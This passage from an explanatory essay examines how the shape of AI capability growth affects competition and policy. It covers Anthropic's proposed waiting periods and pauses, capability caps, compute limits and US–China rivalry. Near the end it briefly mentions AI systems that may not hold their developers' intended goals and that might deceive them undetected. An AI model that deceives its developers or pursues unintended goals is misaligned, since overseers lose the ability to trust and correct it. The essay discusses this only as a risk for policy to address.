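The dangers depend on the shape of the curve, but one of them, competition, also steepens the curve by bringing in money, chips and researchers. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first, because the winner had so much to gain. Fisher and Severini think this makes belief in AGI partly self-fulfilling. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

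Safety policy could flatten the curve. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research at the company continues.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. Because a waiting period applies to one model after another, it delays progress more than a single pause does. Lifland gives these median estimates, with high uncertainty, for waiting periods that stay in force throughout the takeoff:

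| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period could even change the shape of the curve, because it sets a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth under Ord's theorem. If each generation doubled the level of AI and the wait were the only delay, a 90-day period would limit growth to about 17-fold a year. A 14-day period would allow about 70-million-fold growth a year, so it would hardly restrain a very fast loop. The limit holds only if the rule covers every improvement, as the AI Futures Project generously assumed for the 60–90-day case. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could keep making smaller improvements with models that didn't count as significantly more capable.

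Amodei also wants to limit the level of AI. WPXI reports that he would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. This would turn the curve into a series of steps, with the length of each step depending on the safety work rather than on the growth rate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees that the frontier needs pacing, according to The Indian Express, and Pachocki has proposed using pretraining loss to limit the pace. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow progress directly and wouldn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

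Rivalry limits all of these measures. Suppose the leader in the earlier example stopped all research for six weeks. At a constant growth rate of 2.2, its technology would be less advanced by a factor of 1.3 than it would otherwise have been. At year 4 of model S, the factor would be 3.3. Once growth has accelerated, a pause therefore puts a company further behind rivals who don't stop, so companies may be least willing to pause when a pause would be most useful.

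Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland argues that the American lead over China is far too short for the years of delay that safety requires, so the two countries probably need an agreement. The group would pause AI research now to buy time for negotiations, and resume as slowly as possible if China were determined to race. Whether such an agreement is possible depends on competition, and could determine whether growth keeps accelerating or settles at a slower pace.

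### Which questions depend on the shape?

Suppose two technologies are growing at the same rate today, one exponentially and the other super-exponentially. The shape of the curve matters for any question we would answer differently for the two. Such questions include whether a six-month lead will stay harmless, whether a regulator that is fast enough now will still be fast enough in three years, how much more we would give up by pausing later, and how far ahead we can forecast from today's pace.

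Other questions depend on the speed of progress during a particular period. How far AI will advance before a law takes effect depends on the growth rate in the months until then, whether that rate is constant or rising. The same is true of whether vaccine factories can keep up with new biological threats. Knowing the shape of the curve helps us predict the growth rate, but measuring the rate directly would be just as useful.

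The shape of the curve affects how much time developers have to find out whether an AI system has the goals they intended, and how powerful the system is if they fail. It does not determine whether the system has those goals, or whether developers could detect that it was deceiving them. The claim that the shape matters more is fairly convincing for competition, because the value of a lead depends so heavily on the growth rate, but much less convincing for unfriendly AI.

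Some policies make sense whatever the curve turns out to be, so governments could begin them before anyone knows whether growth will keep accelerating. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures meant to cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. These include giving governments a better view of how companies use AI in research, developing ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement, and making society more resilient to disruption.
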